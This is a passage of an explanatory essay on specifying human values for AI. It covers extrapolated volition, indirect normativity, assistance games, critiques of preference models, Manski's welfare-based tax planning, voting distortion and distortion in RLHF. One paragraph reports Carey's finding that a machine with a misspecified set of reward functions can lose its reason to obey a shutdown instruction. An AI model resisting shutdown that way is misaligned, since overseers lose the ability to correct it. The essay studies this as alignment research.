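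He came to see most of these rules as optional. He argues that if the machine's first program requires people to compromise, they may have to compromise over whether to remove that requirement. So the extrapolation is only a starting procedure, and the first step is to ask what procedure people would prefer instead. They might choose a different way of extrapolating, or no machine at all.

This lets people correct the programmers' mistakes, but the programmers still have to choose the starting procedure. Yudkowsky accepts that, and also that different reasonable starting procedures might lead to different results, each acceptable by its own standards. Broome's question about what determines the function arises again, because extrapolating how people want us to extrapolate can give different results depending on the procedure we start with.

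The proposal also depends on people's wishes agreeing enough after reflection. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* states the assumption for a single person: with enough time and resources to reflect, her values would converge to some utility function. Yudkowsky doesn't assume that everyone's wishes would converge on everything. Where they don't, the machine should leave options open. That makes the proposal safer if people disagree deeply, but then it specifies less about what is good for them.

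Choosing whose wishes the machine extrapolates is another value judgement. Yudkowsky starts with the billions of people now alive, so animals and future generations have influence only if people today would, on reflection, want them to. His main reason for consulting everybody is that programmers are ordinary people who don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He adopts this principle of fairness without first predicting whether humanity would agree.

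### One person with a great deal of time

Yudkowsky calls his description "poetic", whereas Christiano wanted a definition so exact that a computer could calculate the answer given enough time. His *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) presents what he believed was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

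The definition has four steps:

1. Record what a real person perceives and how she responds.
2. Find the simplest model that would give the same responses.
3. Suppose that this model of her spends a very long time, in a favourable setting with powerful computers, working out what is good.
4. Use whatever utilities she finally settles on.

The machine doesn't have to carry out this calculation. It only has to form a reasonable opinion about the result, much as a mathematician can estimate how many primes there are below 1,000 without finding them. (A standard formula, 1,000 divided by its natural logarithm, gives about 145, and the true number is 168.)

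The definition includes a recording to identify which person we mean, because we can't do that with mathematics alone. This is like pointing at a room before talking about the tallest person in it. The recording doesn't have to contain the person's opinions about right and wrong, only enough to identify their way of thinking. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible ways to answer twenty yes-or-no questions, but two people could give the same twenty answers and disagree about the next question. Many models will fit the recording however long it is, and the definition relies on simplicity to choose between them.

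Simplicity did not help us separate a person's goals from her mistakes when we had only her behaviour. Christiano's problem is easier because he only needs a model that predicts what she would say, and he lets her decide which of her past choices were mistakes. But the recording shows her in ordinary life, perhaps over a few days, while the model has to predict what she would say after centuries of thought, which no human has experienced.

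The online discussion *human minds are fragile* raises a related objection. LSD or damage to the prefrontal cortex can greatly change someone's beliefs or moral judgements, so a slightly inaccurate model might have very different values from the real person. Christiano replied that this sensitivity makes a person easier to specify. If small errors in the model cause large differences in behaviour, we can reject the model because its responses will soon differ from the recorded ones. This reply is convincing for errors that affect everyday behaviour, but a model could match every recorded response and still go wrong after more than a century of reflection.

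Even with an accurate model of a person, a designer has to make value judgements. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* reports that its author is less charitable when hungry, which seems a reason to leave hunger out of the simulation. But experiencing hunger may also be part of why people sympathise with those who suffer. The designer might let the simulated person feel hungry but not make decisions until they have eaten, which would still be a judgement about which states of mind are good for moral thinking. The designer also has to decide how long the reflection lasts and whose mind to use, and asking for utilities at the end assumes that they are a suitable form for the answer.

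If almost anyone who thought for long enough would reach the same conclusion, the choice of person and the length of the reflection wouldn't matter much. The blog's author considers this possible but wouldn't bet the future on it. If different people would reach different conclusions, choosing one person to reflect on behalf of everyone means choosing whose values prevail, unless she decides to defer to others. The author therefore prefers Yudkowsky's proposal as the more democratic one.

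Christiano has since moved away from relying on hypothetical people whose lives are so unlike ours. In a later version, the people who give the answers live in the real world under the machine's protection, and can pass the decision on in small steps to people who are a little better informed. This reduces the need to predict how people would reflect in very unfamiliar conditions, but it can give them a selfish reason to hide mistakes. Someone who has become wiser may realise that a past decision was wrong, but if she reports it, the machine might choose a different course of events in which she never exists.

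### Serving a preference the machine doesn't know

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues, describes situations in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences while still learning what they are. These situations, now often called assistance games, do not require imagining centuries of reflection.

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) describe a game between a human and a robot in which only the human knows the details of the reward function. Both players try to maximize this reward. The designer can therefore specify the robot's goal as "whatever this person wants" before the person has expressed any wishes.

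Because both players have the same goal, the person has a reason to teach the robot. Suppose she wants soup. She could start by chopping onions, which she would also need for a stew, or by taking out the blender, which she would need only for soup. Even if she would otherwise start with the onions, taking out the blender first may be worthwhile because the robot can then infer what she is making. When Malik and colleagues solved larger versions of the game, the human player behaved like a teacher, and the robot achieved more for her when it interpreted her actions as teaching.

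The machine can also ask. Suppose it is arranging a holiday and has three options:

- A is a non-refundable ticket to the mountains. It is worth 10 if the user wants the mountains and −10 if she wants the sea.
- B is a non-refundable ticket to the sea, with these values reversed.
- C is a travel voucher, which is worth 2 either way.

Asking her first lowers the payoff by 1, because she dislikes interruptions. She always answers truthfully, so the machine can then buy the right ticket, and asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9. If p is the machine's probability that she wants the mountains, buying A without asking is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

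| Probability that she wants the mountains | Buy A | Buy B | Buy C | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| 70% | 4 | −4 | 2 | 9 |
| 95% | 9 | −9 | 2 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | −9.8 | 2 | 9 |

At even odds, the machine's best option without asking is the voucher, worth 2, so it asks. At 99 per cent, buying A is worth 9.8, so it doesn't ask. It asks whenever the probability is between 5 and 95 per cent.

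The goal is the same in every row, so whether the machine consults her depends on the prior probability its designer chose. That prior is a claim about what users want, and it may be false. Suppose the designer sets it at 99 per cent, but only 80 per cent of users want the mountains. The machine buys A for everyone and averages 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, when asking would have given 9. Even odds would be a safer assumption, but they are also a claim about users. If 99 per cent really do want the mountains, a machine that starts from even odds still always asks, and so averages 9 instead of 9.8.

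The designer makes other empirical claims, including one about how much the user dislikes being interrupted. If she disliked it enough to subtract 9 from the value of asking, asking would be worth only 1, and at even odds the machine should buy the voucher. The machine can't ask her how much she minds without interrupting her.

It also has to assume something about how her answers relate to her wishes. If she gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, asking at even odds would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 7. Malik and colleagues' method lets the designer drop the assumption that the human is perfectly rational, but the designer has to replace it with another account of human behaviour.

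The worst errors come from giving a possible preference a probability of zero. If the designer never considered that somebody might want to stay at home, no answer or observation could lead the machine to that conclusion. A machine that is uncertain in the right way will treat an instruction to shut down as evidence that it is doing something wrong. Ryan Carey showed in 2017 that mistakes in the machine's set of possible reward functions, such as leaving out the person's real preferences, can remove this reason to obey.

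The value judgements in an assistance game are easy to overlook because the goal sounds deferential. In its basic form, the game has one user with fixed preferences, and other people matter only if she cares about them. With several users, the machine needs a rule for weighing their preferences against each other. If its actions could change what a user wants, as a career in banking would change what the struggling artist wants, it also needs a rule for choosing which of her preferences to serve. The game can include these rules, but they don't follow from the instruction to give her what she wants.

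### When the methods disagree

We might try to avoid choosing between these proposals by using whichever is most convenient. We can often tell what someone wants from what she does, says or regrets, and the three usually agree. Someone who regrets a purchase will probably complain about it and not buy the same thing again.

Stuart Armstrong, whose theorem about planners and rewards appeared in the previous section, argues that we can't rely on this agreement. He imagines a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms. Its residents could judge the weather equally well by temperature, air pressure, wind or cloud cover, because the four always change together. On the first cold, clear day, residents who used different measures would judge the weather differently.

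A powerful machine might take people far outside the situations in which our methods of inferring their values agree. That wouldn't always be a mistake, since most of us would want it to create a world without extreme poverty. But in an unfamiliar world, people's choices, statements, regrets and extrapolated wishes might all indicate different values. To decide which method to trust, we would need to know what they were all supposed to measure. Armstrong concludes that we first need a theory of what human values are.

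He adds that each method already fails in ordinary life. In 1919 several Chicago White Sox players were trying to lose, so anyone who inferred their goals from the usual aim of baseball would have been wrong. People don't always say what they think in court, and they pay to be frightened at the cinema. We recognise most of these exceptions intuitively, but nobody has written down the full set of rules we use, and people disagree about some of them.

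Defenders of indirect normativity reply that a reflective procedure differs from an instrument like the barometer. The people in Christiano's procedure could ask what values are and which methods to trust. They could also read Armstrong's objections, and would have far longer to answer them than we do. If they couldn't find the right theory, it is unclear how we could do better now. Bostrom similarly argued that we should leave as much of the reasoning as possible to a machine whose beliefs are more likely than ours to be true.

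Armstrong accepts that our wiser selves could define much of what we value, but he doesn't think they could define all of it. They might give in to social pressure, be won over by a future that only looks wonderful, or change themselves before they noticed that anything was wrong. He argues that we can't define human values as whatever the procedure produces, because we can already describe ways it could go wrong. His critics answer that people inside the procedure could also anticipate such failures, and could keep part of the group separate to check on the rest.

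Armstrong is right about the definition. If we can say that a procedure gave the wrong answer, we must have some other standard in mind, however vague. Yudkowsky seems to agree, since he writes that it may be hard to define people's volition so that it matches "what we intuitively want". But that doesn't mean we need a complete theory first. Long before people understood heat, they could tell that a thermometer next to a fire was no guide to the weather. A list of known failures might be enough to improve a procedure, even if it can't guarantee the result.

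Armstrong's attempt to build a theory shows how many choices such a theory would require. He considers someone who has never thought about liposuction. She will come to oppose it if she first hears of it in a sentence that begins "lazy people can cheat by", but not if the sentence begins "efficient people can optimise by". Suppose her wish to avoid it would have a weight of 60 out of 100 in the first case and 0 in the second. If both cases are equally likely, the average weight is 30. If the first has a 90 per cent chance, the average is 54.

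Armstrong proposes averaging only over futures in which a person develops her views without improper influence from the machine. Somebody then has to decide what counts as improper influence and how likely each of the remaining futures is. Armstrong says he is looking for an "adequate" way to resolve people's conflicting values, not an elegant one.

Armstrong's later work treats the problem as one of extending concepts to new situations. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses whether an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog, and how to adapt "mass" to special relativity. Greaves compared the latter to making "well-being" exact. If "human values" is just as indefinite, several extensions might fit how we now use the phrase, and we would have to choose between them.

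### Are preferences the right thing to describe?

Some critics think these proposals have the wrong goal. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, say it is "far from obvious" that we should align machines with human preferences, because some humans are sociopaths and sadists. They also note that people who use phrases like "human preferences" often leave the meaning of those phrases to intuition.

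In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to representing values as preferences. Suppose a woman visits a sick friend instead of going to a concert. We can know that she ranks the visit above the concert without knowing whether she went out of loyalty or fear of gossip. If a second friend falls ill and nobody would know whether she visited, loyalty would still give her a reason to go, but fear of gossip wouldn't. We therefore can't tell from her first ranking what she would value in the new case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that utility numbers can't represent values that a person is unable to measure against each other.

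One proposal is that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. A good doctor already follows standards that don't depend on working out each patient's utility function. A designer could write down such standards before she knew what an individual user wanted, but she would instead need to know a good deal about the role and about what the people affected would accept.

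Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman suggest a different format in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They describe a value by what a person pays attention to when she makes a meaningful choice. A chatbot interviews people about difficult situations, such as advising a girl who is considering an abortion, and helps them describe what they would pay attention to. Participants then judge whether one value is wiser than another in that situation, and the researchers combine these judgements in a "moral graph".

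The researchers tried this with 500 Americans, and about 89 per cent felt that the process represented them well. That is encouraging on such divisive questions, although people can feel well represented by a process that misrepresents their values. The graph also depends on a rule for combining judgements when participants disagree about which value is wiser, so the problem of aggregation remains even though the researchers are no longer aggregating ordinary preferences.

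*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Lowe, Klingefjord, Zhi-Xuan and others, 2025) extends the criticism to institutions. It argues that preference orderings and utility functions can't easily distinguish lasting values from passing wants, or represent goods that people share. For example, someone who keeps scrolling through a social media feed prefers the next post to putting the phone down, but a company that satisfies this preference may not be giving her anything she values. The paper recommends "thick models of value", which would record how values relate to one another and to people's social lives.

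Preference theorists have a reply to each of these objections. They never meant to count every impulse, and can give more weight to what the woman with the phone would want on reflection. They can allow gaps in people's rankings where people can't compare two values. They can also include reasons in the options. A loyal friend would rather live in a world where she visits out of loyalty than in one where she visits out of fear, and her ranking of worlds described in this much detail would contain everything the critics want to record.

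She can also point out that the critics are mainly asking what machines should do, while her theory concerns what is good for people. She might agree that a machine should refuse to help a sadist and still think that he would be better off if it helped him.

The reply about reasons has a drawback, as it did with Maurice's and Mauricette's holidays. Preferences over fully described worlds may be able to represent everything people value, but nobody chooses between fully described worlds. The theorist would have to ask the woman why she visited her friend and infer her preferences from the answer.

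## How much must be learned before the rule can guide a choice?

Asking people about their reasons takes time, and a government can't question everyone about everything. Even if it has decided to maximize total utility and chosen a common scale for measuring it, how well it can follow that rule depends on what it knows about people's preferences.

### Choosing with no data

A town that knows nothing about its residents' preferences can still accept the Pareto condition, since an option that everyone prefers must also have the greater total. But it can't apply the condition until it learns whether everyone agrees, and usually they won't. If each of three residents is equally likely to prefer the park or the pool, all three agree a quarter of the time. With twenty residents, they all agree about once in 500,000 cases.

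Some general knowledge about people helps a little. Manski (2014), in *Identification of income–leisure preferences and evaluation of income tax policy*, begins by assuming only that people prefer more income to less and more leisure to less. One of his examples compares a flat tax of 20 per cent with a progressive tax of 15 per cent on the first $50,000 and 25 per cent on the rest. Both take $20,000 from an income of $100,000. The flat tax takes more from smaller incomes and less from larger ones. Suppose three workers currently pay the progressive tax:

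| Worker | Full-time pay | Hours now | Effect of switching to the flat tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $90,000 | Full time | She keeps less for any number of hours, so she loses. |
| Bob | $150,000 | Full time | He keeps $120,000 instead of $117,500 for the same work, so he gains. |
| Cal | $150,000 | Half time | He keeps $60,000 instead of $61,250 for the same work, but full-time work now pays him more. |

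We know without asking them that Ann loses and Bob gains. Cal might gain by switching to full-time work, but that depends on how much he values his free time. Since Ann and Bob disagree, the Pareto condition doesn't rank the two taxes. The same is true of any reform with both winners and losers, including most that governments argue about.

### Ranking taxes with partial knowledge

To compare totals, the government needs to know people's preferences. Preferences affect how much people work, and therefore how much money the tax raises. They also determine how much each person gains or loses.

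Economic theory doesn't settle even whether people will work more or less when taxes rise. A higher tax makes work less rewarding, which is a reason to work less, but it also leaves people poorer, which is a reason to work more. Manski observes that economists now largely agree that higher taxes reduce work, whereas in the early twentieth century the consensus was that they increase it. He suspects that the present consensus may result from economists' models, which usually assume that everyone in a broad group responds the same way.

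He invented a population and calculated what a researcher could infer about it under various assumptions. People could earn between $50,000 and $400,000 for full-time work, distributed roughly as among American men in 2011. They could work full time, three-quarter time, half time or not at all. The current tax took 20 per cent of income up to $100,000 and 30 per cent of the rest, and the proposed tax took a flat 25 per cent. The researcher had to predict the revenue per person from the flat tax.

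| What the researcher knows or assumes | Possible revenue per person |
|---|---|
| Wages only | $0 to $18,969 |
| Also people's current hours, and that they prefer more income and leisure | $593 to $18,969 |
| Also that preferences have the same distribution at all wages up to $200,000, and likewise at all wages above that | $3,744 to $14,149 |
| Also that everyone's utility function has a standard form | $6,883 to $10,444 |

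The standard form in the last row is

U = (αY^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Y is income and L is leisure, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The number α measures how much the person cares about income, and ρ measures how readily she would exchange one for the other. Both can differ between people.

The true answer was $9,211. Revenue under the current tax was $7,652, which lies within even the narrowest range, so a researcher who accepted every assumption in the table still couldn't tell whether the reform would raise more money. Manski then also assumed that everyone in the same wage group has the same ρ. Under that assumption, no distribution of preferences in the higher-wage group could explain the hours people worked, so the data refuted the assumption.

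Predicting a tax reform's revenue is easier than predicting its effect on welfare. Manski considered 21,311 combinations of the preference parameters α and ρ, but they produced only 108 different patterns of behaviour in the lower wage group and 99 in the higher one. Two people can therefore work the same hours as each other under both taxes and still gain or lose different amounts from the reform. Manski concludes that we don't know enough about preferences to rank tax policies credibly. His population is invented and his model of work is very simple, but he argues that more realistic models make the problem harder.

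His analysis also assumes that people choose what they prefer. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) drops that assumption and points out that a planner would then need to know how preferences and mistakes are related across the population, which choices alone don't reveal.

Manski expects more from better data than from new theory. Governments could let regions set different taxes and compare the results, but regions may choose taxes that suit their residents' preferences, which would confuse the comparison. They could assign taxes at random, as American experiments with a negative income tax did in the 1970s. Researchers could also follow the same people as their wages change, or ask them what they would do in hypothetical situations. He thinks these methods would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it.

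### Three ways to choose anyway

The government has to set some tax rate before it knows everyone's preferences. Decision theorists usually describe such a choice by listing the possible states of the world. Manski's *Credible Planning under Uncertainty* (2024) notes that a utilitarian planner's list may have to include possible preferences as well as possible facts about the economy.

Suppose a government thinks people value either leisure or income highly. It has worked out the total utility each of three policies would produce in each case. A policy's regret in a given case is the best total available in that case minus the policy's own total.

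| Policy | People value leisure | People value income | Average | Lowest total | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current tax | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Compromise | 30 | 75 | 52.5 | 30 | 25 |
| Flat tax | 10 | 100 | 55 | 10 | 30 |

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, first rules out any policy that is never better than some other policy and sometimes worse. All three policies here survive that test. He then describes three criteria for choosing between those that remain:

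- Expected welfare: give each case a probability and choose the policy with the highest average total. At even odds, this is the flat tax.
- Maximin: choose the policy whose lowest total is highest. This keeps the current tax.
- Minimax regret: choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. This selects the compromise.

In symbols, let w(c, s) be the total from policy c in state s. The criteria then require us to find, respectively,

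max over c of Σ π(s) w(c, s),

max over c of the minimum over s of w(c, s),

min over c of the maximum over s of [max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)],

where π(s) is the probability of state s and d can be any available policy.

Expected welfare is the obvious criterion for a government with good evidence about the probabilities. A government with no such evidence may choose a policy based on probabilities it has made up. In the example, the flat tax is best if the probability that people value leisure is below 5/9, the compromise is best between 5/9 and 7/9, and the current tax is best above 7/9. An assistance game similarly depends on a designer's guess about a user's wishes.

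Maximin needs no probabilities but can lead to extremely cautious choices. It would select the current tax even if the flat tax produced a total of a million when people value income. Minimax regret accounts for such missed gains, but *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) warns that its choice can depend on options that nobody chooses. For example, if the government can't keep the current tax, the best total when people value leisure falls from 40 to 30. The flat tax's largest regret is then 20 and the compromise's is still 25, so minimax regret selects the flat tax. Arrow objected to the 0–1 scale for a similar reason.

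The government could also apply different taxes to different people. If it randomly assigned the compromise to two thirds of people and the flat tax to the rest, its largest regret would fall to about 17, assuming the total is the weighted average of the totals under the two taxes. It would also learn how people respond to each tax, but people with the same income would pay different amounts. *What is the general Welfare?* (Manski 2025) distinguishes giving people the same chances from actually treating them the same, and observes that American income tax law requires the latter.

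### What a vote reveals

A government that knows how well off people are now can learn something from a vote. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, considers a vote between the status quo and a new proposal. He assumes that everyone votes for the option they prefer and that people's utilities can be compared on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose everyone now has a utility of 0.6, and 55 per cent vote for the proposal. Under the proposal, each supporter would have a utility between 0.6 and 1, and each opponent would have one between 0 and 0.6. The average would therefore be at least 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 and at most 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.82. The second row of the table starts from a status quo of 0.3.

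| Utility now | Votes for proposal | Possible average under proposal | Largest regret from keeping status quo | Largest regret from adopting proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 55% | 0.33 to 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.12 to 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

The present average always falls inside the possible range, so the vote never establishes which option has the greater total. A planner using maximin would always keep the status quo. One using minimax regret would reject the first proposal despite majority support and adopt the second despite majority opposition. Manski shows that this criterion favours a proposal whenever its share of the vote exceeds the present average utility. When people are already well off, they have less to gain and more to lose from a change, so it makes sense to require more support. He knows of no voting procedure that works this way. Introducing one would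 require measuring present welfare on a comparable scale, which is much harder than counting votes.

### The cost of knowing only rankings

Usually a town has only people's votes or rankings. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a way to measure what it might lose as a result in 2006. A rule's distortion is the largest possible value of

best total utility available ÷ total utility of the option the rule chooses,

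over all rankings people might submit and all utilities consistent with them. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds the best option. For a rule that chooses at random, the lower figure is its expected total.

The ratio has no upper limit unless we restrict the utilities. Researchers often assume that nobody's utility for any option is negative and that each person's utilities sum to 1. Suppose 100 residents have these utilities, with 0 as the value of an empty lot:

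| Option | 51 residents | 49 residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 0.51 each | 0 each | 26.01 |
| Pool | 0.49 each | 1 each | 73.99 |

The majority chooses the park, although the pool's total is more than 2.8 times the park's. If the park's supporters cared even less about the difference and the vote were even closer, the ratio would approach 3.

The town could toss a coin instead. Each person's two utilities sum to 1, so the expected total is 50 whatever those utilities are. With 51 votes for the park, the best possible total for either option is 75.5, so the coin's ratio is never more than 1.51. But a coin toss is a strange recommendation if the town has good reason to think that residents all care to about the same degree. Distortion measures only the worst case, and a coin toss limits the loss in that case but gives up some utility in others.

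The loss also depends on the utility scale. If the park and the pool were the only options, the majority would always be right on a 0–1 scale.

### What happens with more options?

The possible loss grows quickly for deterministic rules, which don't use chance. Suppose there are ten options and nine groups of 100 residents. Each group has a different favourite, and everyone ranks the tenth option, a playground, second.

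If the rule picks the playground, residents might value their favourites at 1 and the playground at 0, giving it a total of zero. If the rule picks one group's favourite, say the park, that group might value all ten options almost equally, at about 0.1 each, while everyone else might value their own favourite and the playground at 0.5 each. The park's total would then be 10 and the playground's would be 10 + 800 × 0.5 = 410, 41 times as much. With m options and m − 1 such groups, the ratio is m(m − 2)/2 + 1, or 181 with 20 options.

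The distortion of any deterministic rule therefore grows at least roughly in proportion to m². Choosing the option with the most first places achieves about this rate. At least 1/m of residents rank the winner first, and each values a favourite at 1/m or more, so the winner's average value is at least 1/m² per resident. No option can average more than 1, so the distortion is at most m². *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) notes that deterministic rules that use full rankings can't improve on this rate of growth.

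Rules that use chance can do much better. Craig Boutilier and colleagues proved that the distortion of such rules must grow at least in proportion to √m. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) presents the first rule to match that rate. The rule uses a small committee of options, chosen so that as many people as possible have one of their high-ranked options on it. The rate is the same if we scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 instead of making them sum to 1.

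We can see why some loss remains in a case with 100 options and ten groups of ten people, where each group has a different favourite. Any lottery gives at least one of these favourites a chance of 1/10 or less. That group might value its favourite at 1 and every other option at 0, while everyone else values all options at about 0.01. The favourite would then have a total value of about 10.9, but the lottery's expected total would be at most about 0.1 × 10.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.9.

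*Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) describes these growth rates as well understood and turns to calculating the exact distortion of particular rules. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) instead looks for better results by assuming that a person's utility for an option depends on how she weighs its features. With d features, the distortion of any deterministic rule still grows at least in proportion to d², but d may be much smaller than the number of options.

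A stronger assumption is that people and options have positions in some space, and that an option is worse for a person in proportion to her distance from it. Suppose a road has a possible pool site at each end. Of 100 residents, 51 live just west of the middle and 49 live beside the eastern site. The majority chooses the western site, which makes the residents travel almost three times as far in total as the eastern one would. Under this assumption, the best deterministic rules never choose a site that makes the total distance more than three times the smallest available, however many sites there are.

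More detailed votes help too. According to *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026), a rule that uses chance can guarantee a ratio of 4 given only the winner of each pairwise vote, and 3 given the margins as well. With full rankings, such a rule can guarantee a ratio just over 2.5, and none can guarantee one below about 2.11. These guarantees assume that a mile matters equally to everyone, which requires comparing people as well as knowing how each one ranks the sites.

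### A few more questions

In the example of the 100 residents, the town could prevent most of the possible loss by asking each resident one more question: "Would you rather have your second choice for certain, or a one-in-three chance of your favourite and otherwise an empty lot?" Someone who values her favourite at x and her second choice at 1 − x prefers the gamble if x/3 is more than 1 − x, that is, if x is above 0.75. The pool's 49 supporters choose the gamble and the park's 51 supporters don't.

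The pool's total is then at least 49 × 0.75 + 51 × 0.25 = 49.5, and the park's is at most 50.5. If we choose the pool, the park's total can be at most about 1.02 times as large. Without the question, we could have chosen the park when the pool's total was 2.92 times as large.

Long lists of options need more questions, but far fewer than one per option. Ebadian and colleagues report a 2021 result by Georgios Amanatidis and colleagues that, if people have already ranked m options, asking each person a number of questions proportional to (log m)² is enough to keep distortion below a fixed limit, however large m is.

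To see why so few might be enough, suppose a resident has ranked 1,024 options. Her utilities fall as we go down the ranking, so we can find the last option she values at least half as much as her favourite by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about ten questions. With ten more, we can find the last option she values at least a quarter as much, and so on. After about 100 questions, we know the value of every option relative to her favourite to within a factor of two, except those she values less than a thousandth as much.

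Sometimes people need to rank only some of the options. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* reports that a rule using chance can achieve the best possible growth rate, √m, when people list only about their top √m of m options, or about ten out of 100. Ebadian and colleagues cite evidence that, when several projects must be chosen within a budget, asking people which projects are worth at least a certain amount to them helps more than asking for a complete ranking.

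All these results assume honest answers. If the park's supporters guessed how the town would use their replies, they could claim to prefer the gamble, and the park would win again. Rankings are safer because some randomized rules give nobody a reason to misreport them. The distortion of these rules grows only slightly faster, in proportion to √(m log m).

### Comparisons for training AI systems

AI developers face a version of this problem when they train a language model on people's choices between two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit one set of scores to everyone's choices, as if a single person had made them, and then train the model to produce high-scoring answers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far the resulting average utility could fall below the maximum.

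They assume that people choose inconsistently when they care little about the difference. Someone whose utilities for two answers are u(x) and u(y) chooses x with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

where a larger β means more consistent choices. This randomness is useful because it reveals something about how much people care. If the 100 residents chose this way with β at 5, the park's supporters would pick it only about 52 per cent of the time, while the pool's supporters would almost always pick the pool. The pool would get about 73 per cent of the votes.

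But strong preferences can't affect the vote much more than moderate ones, because the probability of choosing an option can't exceed 100 per cent. Suppose β is 10, 60 people prefer x to y by 0.3, and 40 people prefer y to x by 1. The first group picks x about 95 per cent of the time, so x gets 57 per cent of the votes, although the second group has more at stake in total, 40 against 18. If choices were less consistent, with β at 5, y would narrowly win. More consistent choices can therefore make it harder to find the option with the greatest total welfare.

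Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below about β/2, even with unlimited people. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in pairwise votes, achieves this limit. The ratio for standard reinforcement learning from human feedback can be about twice as large. It can grow exponentially with β when developers also require the trained model to stay close to the original one, as they usually do. These results, like those for elections, are worst cases and don't measure how much users lose in practice.

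*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) applies the same model of choice to familiar voting rules. Points voting does well, but plurality veto does badly, even though it is among the best rules when people's dislike of an option is modelled as their distance from it and they vote consistently. A theorist who can't observe people's utilities therefore still has to know something about how those utilities affect their votes in order to pick a good rule.
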